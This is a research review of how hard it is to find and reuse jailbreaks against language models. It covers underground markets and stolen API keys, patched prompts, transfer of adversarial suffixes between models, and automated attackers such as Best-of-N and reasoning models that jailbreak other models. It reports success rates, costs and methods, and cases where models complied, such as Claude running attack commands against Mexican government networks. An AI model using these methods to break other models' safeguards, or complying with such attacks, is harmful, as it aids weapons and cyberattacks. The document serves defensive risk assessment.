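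Attackers can also build a jailbreak into malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a program that takes control of Android phones. It uses a fixed prompt to get instructions from Gemini on where to tap on the screen. The prompt gives Gemini a harmless-sounding role to get past its safety filters. The program sends the prompt automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to jailbreak Gemini once the malware is running. Google disabled the accounts involved.

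Other services appear to sell jailbreaks but don't contain one. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports on Luciferus, a subscription whose seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, covers a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The researchers examined the leaked source code of one "unrestricted" AI service. It used an openly available Mistral model, instructed to act like an AI without limits, and mostly repeated public articles on computer security. Two of the advertised hacking features did not exist. The service had more than 4,000 registered users, but only about 200 had paid.

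In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the underground trade in AI tools had matured and made things easier for criminals with little skill or money. A few months later, it found that criminals were still experimenting and had made no breakthroughs in building such tools. Both can be true, since a tool doesn't have to be new to help a beginner. However, the number of adverts is a poor guide to how many working jailbreaks are for sale.

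### What the buyers pay for

Most published prices are for access to a model, not a jailbreak. According to Maor, Trim's free guide told readers where to buy a black-market key for Claude for $4. A key is a code that lets software use a model and charges the use to someone's account. The guide also suggested renting a server for $3 an hour to run an open model with its refusals removed. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers on criminal forums offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The sellers were new to the forums, but their posts quickly attracted interest.

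Many of the keys are stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers such theft and the underground market for stolen access. Its findings come from investigations of break-ins at companies in North America, South America and Asia-Pacific (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026). Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. A service called Jet Night sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys (David, *LLMjacking*, 2026).

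IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200-a-month subscription to $6. Some sellers also guarantee access by supplying a new login for free if the developer bans the buyer's account.

An assessor can't use these prices to judge how hard a jailbreak is, because a buyer would pay them for harmless use too. They do affect the reuse cost, because they help determine how much money an attacker loses to a ban. Suppose an account costs $4, the developer bans it after ten attempts, and one attempt in a hundred works. An attacker then needs about ten accounts, or $40, for each success. If the seller replaces banned accounts for free, the attacker pays $4 to use the same jailbreak against the same defences.

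Hackers also avoid bans without buying anything. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that groups linked to China were using free software to pool accounts from several AI companies, and had tried to use a script that registers new premium accounts automatically. Pooling can hide one user's requests among everyone else's, which makes suspicious patterns harder for the developer to spot. A difficulty rating that depends on account monitoring to limit repeated attempts can therefore go stale even if the jailbreak never spreads.

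### An old jailbreak on a new model

FAR.AI's May 2026 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that reusing a jailbreak can take little work. *Security Stress Test* reports that the testers used DeepSeek's official interface, as an ordinary customer could, to ask for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request.

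The testers then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without changing a word. It worked on 100% of the requests in every field. They estimated that an attacker would need about 15 minutes. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but this model stayed almost as capable in biology, chemistry and coding as it was without the attacks.

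FAR.AI also developed two new attacks in about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. Using the public text therefore saved an attacker only half an hour compared with the quicker attack. Even without help from social media, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was easy to jailbreak, and an assessor who didn't know about the public text would still have been right to rate the model that way. Publication changes a rating much more when a jailbreak is hard to find, as it would be for the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

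The times come from specialists. FAR.AI describes the attacks as suitable for people with little skill, which is plausible because users only need to paste in text, but it did not report testing them on beginners. One case is also not enough to establish how often old jailbreaks work on new models. Measuring that takes controlled experiments.

DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, and it can't patch the copies people already have. The public jailbreak will stay as easy on those copies as it was in May 2026 unless their owners add protections.

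### Patched texts and surviving methods

Developers who run their own models can block a popular jailbreak, and OpenAI did so in 2023. Shen and colleagues tested 55 widely shared jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The November model refused even to say what one plus one was when the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the question.

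The same model still answered 42% of the test questions when asked directly, so copying a famous jailbreak text had become less effective than using none.

But the safeguard was weak against new wording. When Shen and colleagues automatically reworded the blocked texts, altering about a tenth of the words raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 48% to 86%. The average rose less, from 10% to at most 39%, so the patch still gave some protection. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the patched success rate, though not necessarily to restore the original one.

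A patch can therefore stop a particular text without stopping the method behind it. "Do Anything Now" worked by having ChatGPT play a character who did not have to follow the rules. OpenAI could block the well-known wording, but people could write other characters. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers were still giving Gemini a role, often a security expert, to get help finding software flaws. The group called the technique simple and did not give a success rate, so its continued use doesn't prove that it usually works.

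Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Blocking any one combination would leave an attacker with many others. But they point out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 may be a defence of this kind, though its 99% success rate is for the technique in the original report.

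If a developer's patch blocks the jailbreak's method, the difficulty rating should go back up, because the next attacker has to discover a new method. If the patch blocks only the original text, the attacker may just need a few rewordings, which software can produce. A tester who tries only the original text after a patch cannot tell which kind of patch it was, and would probably rate the jailbreak as harder than it is.

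### Hidden jailbreaks, failed attempts and harm

Some of the most effective jailbreaks may be missing from the public record because people keep them private. Criminals have reason to keep jailbreaks secret, and researchers often have to promise to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers need permission to disclose even problems the company has already fixed. Some researchers post their findings on X instead. Whether a jailbreak becomes public may therefore depend as much on a contract as on how hard the jailbreak was to find.

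Reporting a jailbreak to the developer doesn't always leave a public trace either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company behind Grok, with evidence that it produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated.

Google sees more than outside researchers because it has Gemini's usage records. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" for getting past the core security of leading models. This is useful evidence against the most alarming accounts of the criminal market. But Google can only count the jailbreaks it detects, and a highly effective jailbreak might look like ordinary use. Google also has a commercial interest in its models appearing secure.

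Failed attempts are mostly invisible too. Forums preserve the jailbreaks people thought worth posting, and sellers advertise successes. Developers can see some failures. In February 2026, for example, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a Chinese hacking group that used Gemini several days a week and triggered its safety systems. Google said the model did not comply when the hackers tried to create prohibited capabilities. But a few such cases don't give a success rate, and without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate how much effort a success takes in practice.

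It is even harder to connect a public jailbreak to harm. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, relays findings from the security company Gambit Security about a user who persuaded Claude to help attack Mexican government networks. Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on the networks. Anthropic banned the accounts. The user wrote the prompts in Spanish, and nothing in the account suggests that they came from a public collection, so a count of shared jailbreaks would have missed this harm.

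In another case, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals got past the safeguards of several chatbots to create fake computer-repair instructions, which tricked Mac users into installing software that steals their data. The criminals hosted the instructions on ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Google did not say whether they used one jailbreak or several, or where they learned to do it. By contrast, thousands of people have voted for jailbreaks on public websites, but their votes show only that a text was popular, not what anyone did with it.

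## Experiments on whether a jailbreak for one model works on another

An assessor usually rates a jailbreak by how hard it was to find on the model it broke. But an attacker can look for jailbreaks on a weaker model, or on an open model running on their own computers, and then try them on the target. If one works there, the target may be far easier to jailbreak than the rating suggests.

How much money this saves depends on how often jailbreaks transfer. Suppose, with invented figures again, that finding a jailbreak directly on a well-guarded model costs $10,000, finding one on an open model costs $200, and trying it on the guarded model costs almost nothing. If one in ten transfers, the attacker needs about ten, which cost $2,000. If only one in fifty transfers, the cost is $10,000, and starting with the open model saves no money. It may still be worth doing, because no developer can see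 the attempts on the attacker's own computers or suspend an account over them.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which predates ChatGPT, describes short strings that make a language model go wrong whatever text they are added to. Once someone shares such a string, anyone can use it. If it also works on other models, attackers don't need access to the internals of the model they target.

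### Attacks computed on open models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search to find suffixes, strings that a user adds to the end of a harmful request. The search needs access to a model's internals, so they ran it on the small open chatbots Vicuna and Guanaco. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models, using 388 harmful requests.

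| Target | No suffix | Best suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. This fairly measures what a patient attacker could achieve, but it overstates each suffix's reliability. The PaLM 2 figures use an even looser standard, because Zou and colleagues generated eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

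They also found that a longer search could make a suffix less effective on other models. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while success on the models used to compute the suffix kept rising. The search had apparently begun to fit the suffix to quirks that other models didn't share.

These models are long out of date, so the table is mainly of historical interest, but it started a debate about why some targets were so much easier to jailbreak than others. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

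### Why a later test found less transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same combinations of open models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. A few targets, such as MPT-7B, were vulnerable to some of the suffixes. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, adding a suffix to a direct request did not raise its success rate on average. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 7B did not even work reliably on Llama 2 13B, or vice versa.

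The two results are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the high success rate on GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Much of the difference between the results comes from which models they attacked. They included open models trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. These models were hard to break even with suffixes computed directly on them, which raised the success rate on Llama 2 13B by an average of only 4 percentage points.

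Meade and colleagues also measured success differently from earlier work. They averaged the success rates of three suffixes instead of reporting the best one, and subtracted the success rate without a suffix. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, whereas earlier work had searched the answers for particular phrases. They also used a more varied set of requests, since 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb".

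The researchers tested only one type of attack and stopped each search after 24 hours, so they showed that the method was unreliable but did not rule out transferable suffixes. The later version of the paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, has a more cautious title and reports "poor and inconsistent transfer".

Rating models by how often they refuse can mislead, because a model that refuses almost all direct harmful requests may still be easy to jailbreak. In a side experiment, Meade and colleagues trained a new model on the answers of Llama 2 7B, and it learned to refuse almost as well as the original. It gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average across five sets of direct harmful requests. But it did not learn the original's resistance to attack, and the suffix search broke it within a few steps.

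Newer attacks of this kind haven't closed the gap. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an improved suffix, computed on Vicuna, that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low. Attacks hidden in images did no better in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). Compared with asking directly, adding an image computed on a small Qwen model raised the success rate on GPT-5 from 24% to 26% and lowered it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30% to 20%.

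### Similar models and strong attacks

An assessor would like to know in advance which jailbreaks will transfer between models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest.

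To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in its internal activations. They then measured how far the two models' lists overlapped:

Similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either model

If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, they would share 50 links out of 150, a similarity of 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure shouldn't depend on how either model refuses.

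Angell and colleagues then tested whether a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a jailbreak that worked on the second model was stronger on the first than a jailbreak that failed, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. They found no pair of very similar models for which strength predicted success poorly. Strength also predicted success well for some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

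AUROC could be high for a target on which only a few jailbreaks work, provided those few were also the strongest on the source model, so an assessor should not read it as a transfer rate. A high AUROC does help an attacker choose which jailbreaks to try first, which reduces the number of attempts needed for each success.

The experiment's second part gives better evidence that similarity between models helps jailbreaks transfer. In three pairs of models from different families, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Similarity rose in every pair, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and strong jailbreaks for the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated. The training required no harmful requests to the imitated model, so account monitoring that looks for such requests would miss this stage of an attack, although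 it might still catch the attempts that follow.

Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusing. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best predictor of a suffix's transfer was how far it pushed the activations away from this direction, which points to a possible mechanism for transfer.

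But optimising an attack heavily for one model can make it work less well on others, as Zou and colleagues had already seen. *JailBound* (2026) compares two ways of choosing attacks computed on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the more aggressively optimised set transferred less well. The attacks also didn't always work better on other Qwen models than on Llama: they worked about 50% of the time on both the smallest Llama model and a Qwen model of similar size, and less often on two other Qwen models.

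### Whether shared training data explains transfer

Many developers train on much the same public text, which could give their models the same weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three models that had been separately pretrained (pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text). They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each of the resulting models.

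For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between the individual prompts' success rates on the two models. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| What the two models shared | Correlation | Chance that a prompt reliable on one was reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same text, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
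| Neither the run nor the text | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Pretraining two models on the same text made little difference to whether a jailbreak for one worked on the other. Starting them from the same pretraining run mattered much more, because chance events in pretraining affect which jailbreaks work. Models that shared neither the text nor the run still had most of their weaknesses in common. The most effective tenth of prompts for one model worked about 92% as often on a model trained separately on different text as on the first. This may be because both models in every pair had the same kind of safety training.

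The best jailbreak was much less stable. Of 91 techniques, the one that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after the safety training was repeated, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A developer who retrains a model from scratch may therefore need to rate its jailbreaks again, even if the data and the safety training haven't changed.

These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots have. Chang and colleagues also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and their automated judge missed many refusals. But when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, they found the same gap between shared and separate runs.

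The result doesn't refute Zou and colleagues' explanation for GPT-3.5. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which is different from training on the same web pages, and the imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that training on another model's answers does make jailbreaks transfer. Taken with the Llama 2 copy that refused well but was easy to jailbreak, the experiment also suggests that imitation passes on a model's weaknesses more readily than its defences.

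### From stronger models to weaker ones

Jailbreaks usually transfer better from more robust models to less robust ones than the other way around. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents, which use tools on a user's behalf. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer often had similar weaknesses.

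For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), researchers took 2,679 successful attacks from a later competition and replayed them on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

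These attacks were prompt injections, so the rates may not apply to jailbreaks typed by a user. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate transfer. When the researchers replayed the attacks, some failed even on the model where they had first succeeded, so a failure on a second model does not always mean that the attack doesn't transfer.

A jailbreak that took great skill to find on the strongest model may be easy to reuse on weaker ones, so its "hard" rating shouldn't carry over to them. Jailbreaks found on weak models seem much less likely to work on strong ones.

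*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tests attacks that build up a conversation before making the harmful request. Among four open models, attacks found on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worked only 2% of the time on gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's larger open model, while 70% of those found on gpt-oss-120B worked on the Qwen3 model. The researchers then took the 40 attacks that worked best on gpt-oss-120B and replayed them, unchanged, on commercial models.

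| Target | Highly harmful answer (4 or 5 out of 5) | Most harmful answer (5 out of 5) | Complete refusals, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 |

At a hypothetical price of $200 per attack, getting a highly harmful answer would cost about $290 on GPT-5 and $1,140 on Claude Opus 4.7. If only the most harmful answers count, the cost on GPT-5 would also be $1,140, so the choice of threshold changes the estimate as much as the choice of model. The success rates apply only to attacks that had already received the top score on gpt-oss-120B. That same model judged the answers, and it may not grade them reliably.

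OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5, so similarities between them could explain some of the transfer, but not the equally high rate on Google's model.

Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, described the same route in a September 2026 interview with CyberScoop, where he discussed jailbreaks found on small open models that transferred directly to the most advanced systems. He is well placed to know, since Gray Swan's platform hosted both competitions. But he also co-wrote the 2023 paper on suffixes and may have had those attacks in mind, so the interview is not clearly independent evidence. Examples of attacks that transferred also don't show how many failed to.

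### One jailbreak on 23 models

Most of these experiments average over many attacks. A safety researcher instead studied a single universal jailbreak, here meaning one that can be used with any harmful request and works across several fields. It combined techniques that were already public. In September 2025, the researcher took two to three hours to make it work reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of four leading models without any adjustment. An assessor who estimated the effort needed to jailbreak each of those three models separately would have counted the same few hours of work three times.

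In 2026, the researcher reported results for 23 models from seven developers on ClearHarm, a benchmark of 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Where possible, each model answered with and without reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models write before they reply. Only answers with a perfect score for harmful detail counted as successes.

The jailbreak succeeded on nearly 100% of requests to Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models, and on all requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It never succeeded on three newer Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when asked directly, so it complied less often with the jailbreak than without it.

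Reasoning often protected models against the jailbreak, cutting its success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% on Kimi K2.5 and from about 20% to zero on its successor, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86% of its reasoning traces. But reasoning did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used it to work out more harmful detail. The same jailbreak on the same model can therefore deserve two difficulty ratings, depending on whether reasoning is on, a setting the user may be able to change.

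The researcher also removed parts of the jailbreak one at a time. Removing one part lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the jailbreak still worked on 47% of requests. A patch aimed at that part might have protected Claude but left Gemini vulnerable.

This is useful evidence about how one attack spreads, but it can't establish a general transfer rate. The researcher chose this jailbreak because it already worked on several models, ran the benchmark once per setting and relied on another model to judge the answers. The prompt is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025, but Grok models were much more resistant in later tests. The researcher had begun reporting the jailbreak to developers in September 2025, which may explain some of the resistance.

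### Refusal training and separate classifiers

Most of the open models in these experiments had only refusal training to protect them, and transfer is easiest to find among such models. It also happened outside the laboratory, when the public jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek's next model. But refusal training varies too much to treat as a single condition. Suffixes that broke models trained on example refusals did not work on the preference-trained Llama 2, and Kimi K3 resisted a jailbreak that had nearly always worked on its predecessor.

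A separate classifier should make transfer harder. A jailbreak found on an open model only had to get past that model's refusals. On a guarded system, it must also get past a classifier that the attacker could not practise on, and that classifier may catch the harmful answer even if it misses the prompt. Angell and colleagues recommend such classifiers for this reason, but did not test any. They argue that developers can't fix the weakness by training the model alone.

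The test of 23 models offers some support. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts with reasoning turned off and for all 179 with it turned on, which suggests that a separate system blocked them. Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick, tested without such a system, answered nearly every prompt. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also resisted every attempt, and the researcher saw no sign of blocking, so better training may have been enough, at least against this jailbreak.

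Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In *JailBound*, attacks transferred least to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Gemini in between, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a similar divide between developers. Those companies differ in their training, their classifiers and much else, and *JailBound* explicitly leaves the cause open. To separate the explanations, a developer would have to run the same transferred jailbreaks on one model with its classifiers on and off. Outsiders can't switch off a hosted model's classifiers, so they can't run this test.

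## Experiments on automated attackers

Like transfer, automation makes jailbreaks easier. A computer does the work, so an attack that once took skill and patience now mostly takes money. This complicates a label such as "high complexity". Suppose a jailbreak fails 9,999 times before it works. Someone typing one attempt a minute would need almost seven days without a break, while a program could make the same attempts unattended. Neither Attack Complexity nor Automatable lets an assessor reflect that difference in a CVSS 4.0 score.

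### What repeated attempts buy

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how success grows with the number of tries. The program makes small random changes to a harmful request, sends it, and has another model grade the answer. It repeats this until it gets a harmful answer or reaches a limit of *N* tries. It doesn't use failed tries to guide later ones, and it needs no access to the target's internals. Across 159 harmful requests, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly, once, worked 0.6% of the time. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the program succeeded on 78% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% with GPT-4o.

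The success rate roughly followed this relation, where ln is the natural logarithm:

−ln(success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. The constant *a* reflects how well the model resists at first, and *b* how quickly that resistance falls with more tries. Fitting the relation to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates at 100 tries (41.2%) and 10,000 tries (78.0%) gives an *a* of about 3.16 and a *b* of about 0.276. With these values, the relation predicts a 62.5% success rate at 1,000 tries, compared with the measured 62.7%.

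Hughes and colleagues also published costs, which make it possible to turn tries into dollars.

| Tries per request | Success rate | Total cost | Requests that succeeded | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.2% | $13.52 | 65 | about $0.20 |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | $135.23 | 100 | about $3.50 |
| 10,000 | 78.0% | $1,352.26 | 124 | about $50 |

These figures are rough. The totals appear to cover all 159 requests, and they rise in proportion to the number of tries even though the program stops working on a request once it succeeds. The early successes therefore probably cost more than the table suggests, and the late ones less. The totals also leave out the researchers' time, including the time they spent checking by hand every answer the grader had flagged.

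Each further success takes more tries because requests differ in difficulty. Some succeed almost at once, and the program spends most of its later tries on the harder ones. If every request had an independent 1% chance on each try, 63% would succeed within 100 tries and practically all within 1,000. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the resulting curve is a clean power law, so it is safer to use the curve for estimates between measured points than far beyond them. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to forecast the result at 10,000, their forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

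An assessor rating this attack therefore has to choose a budget. The attack looks trivial at 20 cents a success and is still cheap for a determined attacker at $50, but 22% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed after 10,000 tries.

The program is easier to reuse than the texts it finds. When the researchers sent successful texts to the same model again, they got a harmful answer 46% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone who copies one of these texts to get an answer to the same request would need about two tries on Claude or seven on Gemini. For a different request, they would have to run the program again.

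Human skill still improved the program's results. Adding another published technique cut the tries needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274, though the prompts were much longer and so each cost more. Against Cygnet, a specially protected model from Gray Swan, the program succeeded on only 5% of requests at first, and on 67% after the researchers rewrote the instructions that accompanied them. FAR.AI has more directly compared the dollar costs of random search and expert guidance.

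### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Other programs have a language model write the attacks, so their success depends on how good that model is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 different targets. The attackers were open models whose refusals the researchers had removed. These models used four published methods that imitate human attackers, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pair and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

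Attackers' success rates rose almost linearly with their test scores (correlation above 0.84). Scores on social-science questions predicted success better than scores on science and engineering questions. This is consistent with the attacks working by persuasion, but a correlation can't establish that.

For any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models' capabilities. Panfilov and colleagues defined the gap with the logit function, logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

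Gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a line for each target. The median line, which leaves out a few early Llama models that fitted poorly, was:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The table applies this line to two invented test scores.

| | Target scores 62% | Target scores 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker scores 62% | 31% | 9% |
| Attacker scores 80% | 68% | 31% |

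Suppose a developer tests a target model against the best open attacker. Both models score 62%, and the attacker succeeds 31% of the time. A year later, another company releases an open model that scores 80%. Used as the attacker, it succeeds against the old target 68% of the time, so the developer's original rating is stale even though nobody has published a new technique or changed the target. If the developer then replaces the target with one that also scores 80%, the new attacker succeeds 31% of the time and the old one only 9%.

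Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. They also forecast that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them in capability. That forecast relies on an assumed human score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a crude stand-in for skill at jailbreaking. But if the forecast is roughly right, ratings based on how long human experts needed to break a system will increasingly overstate the difficulty for attackers who use strong models.

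The evidence for the curve is better where the target is more capable than the attacker. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models predicted results on leading commercial models well, but all of those targets outscored every attacker, so the comparison didn't test attackers stronger than their targets. Four early Llama models were also much harder to jailbreak than their capability scores implied, probably because of their safety training. And a weak model may become a good attacker with training. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since added newer work, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues reply that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

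### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four commercial and open models as attackers, without removing their refusals or training them further. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. For each of 70 harmful requests, every attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, which produced 25,200 messages in total. Three models, two of which were also targets, scored the targets' answers from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

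The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that got the top score with at least one combination of attacker and target, not the share of conversations that succeeded. Only about 2% to 8% of individual answers got the top score, depending on the subject.

Results for single models are more useful to an assessor. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests from at least one target, Grok 3 Mini to 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71%. Qwen3 235B reached 13%, partly because it kept revealing its tactics to the target and sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak instead of carrying it out. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the most resistant, giving top-scoring answers to 2 of the 70 requests (2.86%) across all four attackers. Llama 3.1 70B was next at 33%, while GPT-4o gave top-scoring answers to 61% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. The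 choice of target therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of attacker.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to non-experts. Their attacking models needed no human to steer the conversations, which supports this conclusion. But the models worked from detailed instructions that the researchers had refined through extensive testing, and they failed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. Their persuasion tactics also came mostly from those instructions. Writing the instructions took expertise, but they could then be used for every request and target, so discovery took more effort than reuse, as it does for a handwritten jailbreak. The researchers withheld the instructions from publication, which makes reuse harder for now.

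In a smaller test, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed safety reminder to every message that DeepSeek-R1 sent to the targets. Only 5 of 900 messages then got a top-scoring answer. They did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt, so it's unclear whether it would be practical for developers to use.

### An open toolkit against Claude

These targets are old by now, but Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a public toolkit called HackAgent to attack newer ones. The first were Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 was added some months later. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful intents, which are short descriptions of things a model shouldn't help with, from copyright infringement to child abuse. An open model without refusals served as the attacker.

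The toolkit ran four families of attack. Tree search tries several versions of a request and develops the promising ones. Iterative refinement rewrites a request after each refusal. Persuasion reframes the request once, with no feedback. Static disguises apply fixed encodings and templates.

One model first flagged apparent successes. Five models from five companies then checked them, and Franco counted an answer only if at least four judged it harmful.

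| Target | Attack | Flagged successes that the panel confirmed | Confirmed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Tree search | 54.4% | 8.52% |
| Opus 4.8 | Iterative refinement | 15.5% | 7.66% |
| Opus 4.8 | Persuasion | 55.2% | 3.00% |
| Fable 5 | Tree search | 59.9% | 5.02% |
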